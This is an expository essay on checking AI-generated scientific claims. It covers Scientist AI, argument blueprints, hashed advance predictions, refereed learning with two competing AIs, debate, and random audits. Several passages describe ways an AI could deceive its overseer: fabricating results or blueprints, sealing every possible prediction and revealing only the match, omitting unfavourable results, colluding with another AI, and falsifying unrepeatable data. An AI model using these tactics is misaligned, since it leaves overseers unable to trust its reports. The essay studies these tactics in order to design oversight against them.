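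Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that one cannot infer a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy alone. One reason is that an AI uses the model to choose actions. If the model is accurate for ordinary doses but badly overestimates the benefit of a very high one, the AI may choose the high dose because of that error.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposes a *Scientist AI* that would explain the world and answer questions instead of acting on its own. Its world model generates theories and assigns each one a probability given the data. An inference machine then averages the theories' answers. For a question X and a possible answer Y,

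P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(T | data) × P(Y | X, T)

where the sum runs over the theories T. Bengio says that each question has one correct probability "according to the world model", and this qualification matters a great deal.

A hypothetical Scientist AI in 2011 has only two theories about OPERA's neutrinos. One is that they travelled faster than light, to which it gives a prior probability of one in a million. The other is that random errors made them look early, which would happen one time in a billion. If faster-than-light neutrinos would certainly produce the observed result, the inference machine correctly calculates a 99.9 per cent probability that the neutrinos travelled faster than light. If the AI also considers a hidden timing fault, with a prior probability of 1 per cent, and that fault would also certainly produce the result, the probability of faster-than-light neutrinos falls to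 about one in 10,000. Both calculations are correct, but the first omits the timing fault, which was the true explanation.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the Scientist AI proposal and argues from semantic and engineering assumptions that the system can be accurate. *AI and World Models* (2026) suggests a related Engineer AI, which would design devices and prove them safe, and ordinary software would check the proofs. It notes that the Engineer AI also needs a world model, because any proof of safety depends on the world.

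### A map of the argument

Many scientific arguments are too informal for Lean. For these, Ma proposes a *blueprint*, a graph that accompanies the paper. Its nodes include claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and its arrows show which nodes support or contradict others. Ma adapted the idea from a tool that mathematicians use to plan proofs in Lean. The tool divides a proof into small statements that different people can prove.

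In a blueprint of OPERA's 2011 paper, the claim that the neutrinos arrived early would have arrows from the recorded times, the surveyed distance and the assumed delay in the cable. The node for the cable could show that the team had last measured the delay in 2007, two years before it started taking the disputed data. A reviewer could attach a "risk" node asking for a new measurement without reconstructing the rest of the argument, though somebody would still have had to test the cable.

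Software can find some gaps. One of the roughly dozen rules in Ma's prototype flags any claim that is marked as supported but has no supporting node. The software can't assess the quality of the support, though, and an author can hide a weak step inside a large node. Ma acknowledges that an AI can fabricate a plausible blueprint as well as a plausible paper. The graph may expose an invented result that conflicts with another node, but not one that is consistent with the rest of the graph.

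The author writes a blueprint once, and it may save time for everyone who checks the work. If it takes 20 hours to write and saves each checker two hours, it saves time overall only with more than ten checkers, and few papers get that many careful checks. An AI could change this by writing the blueprint as it works, with very little extra effort. Ma says the saving is still a hypothesis, and suggests comparing how long reviewers take and how many errors they find when they use papers and when they use blueprints.

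Failed experiments are also harder to hide if the AI has to update its record before each experiment. A record written after the research is finished can leave them out, and Ma expects authors to write most of the early blueprints that way.

### Halley's comet

In 1705 the astronomer Edmond Halley predicted that a comet seen in 1682 would return in 1758. He died in 1742, and an amateur astronomer saw the comet on 25 December 1758, so nobody could suspect Halley of inventing the observation or choosing his theory to fit it.

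An AI can give the overseer the same kind of evidence by fixing a prediction before the data exist. If the prediction has to stay secret, the AI can publish a *hash*, a short code calculated from the prediction file. Finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible, so the AI can't change its prediction later. Once the data arrive, the overseer compares them with the prediction. CASP's blind scoring uses the same principle, although some of its protein structures have already been determined when the contestants predict them.

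A correct prediction is stronger evidence if the accepted theory makes it unlikely. Suppose the AI gives an outcome a probability of 60 per cent and the accepted theory gives it 5 per cent. If the outcome occurs, the ratio of the two probabilities is 12. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40/95, or about 0.42. The ratio averages 1 if the accepted theory is right, so it is an e-value of the kind POPPER uses, and the overseer can multiply the ratios from successive predictions. Two successes give 144, above POPPER's threshold of 20, while a success and a failure give only about 5. An AI that predicts what the accepted theory predicts gets ratios close to 1, however often it is right.

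Medicine offers some evidence that registering a trial's main outcome in advance affects the results reported. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun to register their main outcomes publicly in advance, only two did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop.

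An AI could easily cheat by sealing 1,024 files, one for each possible set of results from ten yes-or-no experiments, and later opening only the file that matches all ten results. The overseer therefore needs a register of every prediction the AI has sealed. The data must also come from somebody else, because an AI that runs the experiment can make its own prediction come true.

Even when an honest prediction comes true, that doesn't establish the explanation behind it. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the positions of the planets fairly well for centuries. Making predictions also can't shorten the wait for data, which was 53 years for Halley's prediction of a comet's return.

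### A thousand outcomes and one experiment

A second AI can make up for an overseer's lack of laboratory time. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies an overseer who wants to know which of two models is more accurate and can consult two competing AIs, one of them honest. The models might, for example, predict which compounds kill the bacterium.

1. The overseer picks 1,000 compounds at random and asks both AIs for the outcome of testing each one.
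2. Where the two reports agree, the overseer accepts the outcome.
3. At the first disagreement, the overseer tests that compound.
4. The overseer discards the AI whose report was wrong and uses the other's reports from then on.
5. The overseer chooses the model that made fewer errors on the 1,000 compounds.

Even if the reports differ on 40 compounds, the overseer needs only one experiment, because they can identify the dishonest AI from a single false report. An overseer who has 1,000 correct outcomes will choose the worse model less than 1 per cent of the time if the models' true error rates differ by at least 10 percentage points.

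A competitor helps by showing which outcomes to test. If an AI reporting alone falsified ten of the 1,000 outcomes, one randomly chosen test would have a 1 per cent chance of catching it. An honest competitor's report would differ from the false one on exactly those ten, so testing any one of them would expose the falsification.

Canetti and colleagues have a related method for lists too long to send. Suppose one AI claims that 437 of 1,024 compounds kill the bacterium, but the true number is 436. It must give the number for each half of the list. The two numbers have to add up to 437, so at least one is wrong, and the competitor identifies a wrong one. The first AI then divides that half in the same way. After ten rounds one compound is left, and the overseer tests it. A list of about a million compounds takes twenty rounds but still only one test.

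The overseer can also use this method to choose between two models that are both almost perfect. For any ε above zero, a single test is enough to choose, with high probability, a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. With only one AI to consult, the overseer would need the true outcome for nearly every possible input. However, the two AIs may need an impractical amount of computing, and the paper shows that no general protocol can avoid this unless some famously hard problems are easier than most computer scientists believe.

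The protocol resembles *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to oversee AI. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person judges. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they hadn't read. They were right 60 per cent of the time without help and 88 per cent after a debate between AIs that had read the stories. But the debaters could quote the story, with software marking which quotations were genuine, and there is no such text to quote in a dispute over what a compound does to a bacterium. Canetti and colleagues regard debate's methods and goals as very different from their own, and their overseer settles the dispute with a test instead of judging who argued better.

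### Two honest laboratories that disagree

In the theorem, an honest AI follows the protocol exactly and always reports the true outcome. This standard is demanding, and the guarantee fails if neither AI meets it. If both report the same false outcome, they don't disagree, so the overseer tests nothing.

Canetti and colleagues think the guarantee probably still holds if both AIs are self-interested but have opposing goals. They point out that competing parties already use a similar protocol commercially to check computations. Competition discourages collusion, but two AIs could still make the same mistake, for example because they are copies of one model or because their laboratories bought the same contaminated reagent.

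The theorem also assumes that testing a compound always gives the same answer. Suppose every test is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Two honest laboratories would then disagree on about 95 of the 1,000 compounds, and an overseer who tested one disputed compound would discard one of the laboratories more or less at random. Now suppose one laboratory also reverses 100 of its results on purpose. An overseer who tested one disputed compound would still discard the honest laboratory about 27 per cent of the time. Testing eleven disputed compounds and going by the majority reduces this to about 5 per cent. Moderate noise therefore weakens the method, but the overseer still needs far fewer than 1,000 tests.

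Other disputes are much harder to test. If the AIs disagree about whether a drug prevents strokes over ten years, the test takes ten years and needs many patients. If they disagree about whether a particular patient would have recovered without the drug, no test can settle it.

Both AIs also have to run the experiments to learn the truth. The overseer runs one test instead of the 1,000 it would need working alone, but each AI has to test all 1,000 compounds, which brings the total to 2,001. This makes sense if the AIs control fast robots and the overseer has one technician, but not if the overseer pays for all the experiments. If the AIs only predict the outcomes, the one that tries to be truthful will sometimes be wrong, and the overseer may discard it for an honest mistake.

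### When the overseer cannot choose the test

A second AI may be of little help to overseers who can't run a test on demand. Chemists can take a disputed compound off the shelf and test it, but astronomers have to wait for a star to explode, and epidemiologists often have to study whichever patients arrive.

Suppose two diagnostic models differ only for patients with a rare mutation, who make up a share η of the population. One model classifies these patients as ill and the other as healthy. One of the models is always right, but two AIs disagree about which. Both AIs behave exactly as an honest AI would if its claim were true, so the overseer can't tell from their messages which is lying and learns nothing useful until a patient with the mutation arrives.

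Canetti and colleagues use this argument to prove that an overseer who sees only random cases needs at least c/η of them to get the error below η, where c is a small constant. If one patient in 1,000 has the mutation, this overseer needs about 3,000 patients for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one who has it, whereas an overseer who can ask for a patient with the mutation needs only one.

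The same lower bound applies to an overseer who can choose the tests but learns how common each kind of patient is only by sampling. Suppose each model is wrong about a different rare mutation. The overseer can confirm both errors immediately, but which model is better depends on which mutation is more common.

For some questions, an overseer needs only random cases to check a single untrusted AI. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) considers rules that depend on only k of a patient's recorded yes-or-no features. The AI can run any experiment, while the overseer sees only random patients. For a fixed accuracy, the overseer needs on the order of 2^k patients to get a rule nearly as good as the best one of this kind. With k = 5, that is some multiple of 32, whether the hospital records 50 features or 50,000. However, the result assumes that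 every combination of features is equally common, which is rarely true of real patients.

### Repeating a few results at random

An overseer with one AI and a small laboratory can still audit at random. The AI first reports all its outcomes, and the overseer then secretly picks some of the experiments to repeat. If the AI knew in advance which compounds the overseer would test, it could report those correctly and invent the rest.

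If F of N reported outcomes are false and the overseer repeats k of them, the probability that the audit misses every false one is roughly

(1 − k/N)^F

when F is small compared with N. Repeating 59 of the 1,000 outcomes has a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false outcome if there are 50, but only a 46 per cent chance if there are ten and 6 per cent if there is one. A 95 per cent chance of catching one of ten takes 258 repeats.

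A clean audit of 59 outcomes is therefore good evidence that no more than about 5 per cent of the batch is false, but poor evidence about any particular outcome. If the AI recommends one compound out of the 1,000, the overseer should test it whatever the audit finds, because the audit has only a 6 per cent chance of including it.

An audit needs many more repeats when tests are noisy. If tests are wrong 5 per cent of the time, an honest laboratory's results will differ from the overseer's in about six of 59 repeats. If the laboratory also reverses 5 per cent of its results on purpose, the expected number rises only to eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling the two laboratories apart with 95 per cent reliability would take more than 600 repeats, well over half of the original work.

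Audits may also discourage false reports if developers penalise them in training. Suppose a false report earns the AI a reward g if it escapes and costs a penalty L if the audit finds it. When the overseer audits a share a of the outcomes, lying doesn't pay on average if

aL > (1 − a)g

With 59 audits per 1,000 outcomes, the penalty must be at least 16 times the reward. But this training could teach the AI to falsify only results that nobody can repeat, such as those from a tissue sample that the experiment used up.

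An audit of the results an AI reports can't reveal the results it left out. If the AI tested 3,000 compounds and reported only 1,000 genuine results that suited its conclusion, the audit would find nothing wrong. The overseer can prevent this by choosing the compounds before the experiment and requiring a result for each. An audit in the AI's own laboratory also won't reveal a faulty incubator that affects every test.

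Even if all 1,000 results are genuine, they describe only what happened to bacteria in a dish. Bleach would pass the same test, so finding out whether any of the 437 compounds can safely cure an infection requires a trial in patients.
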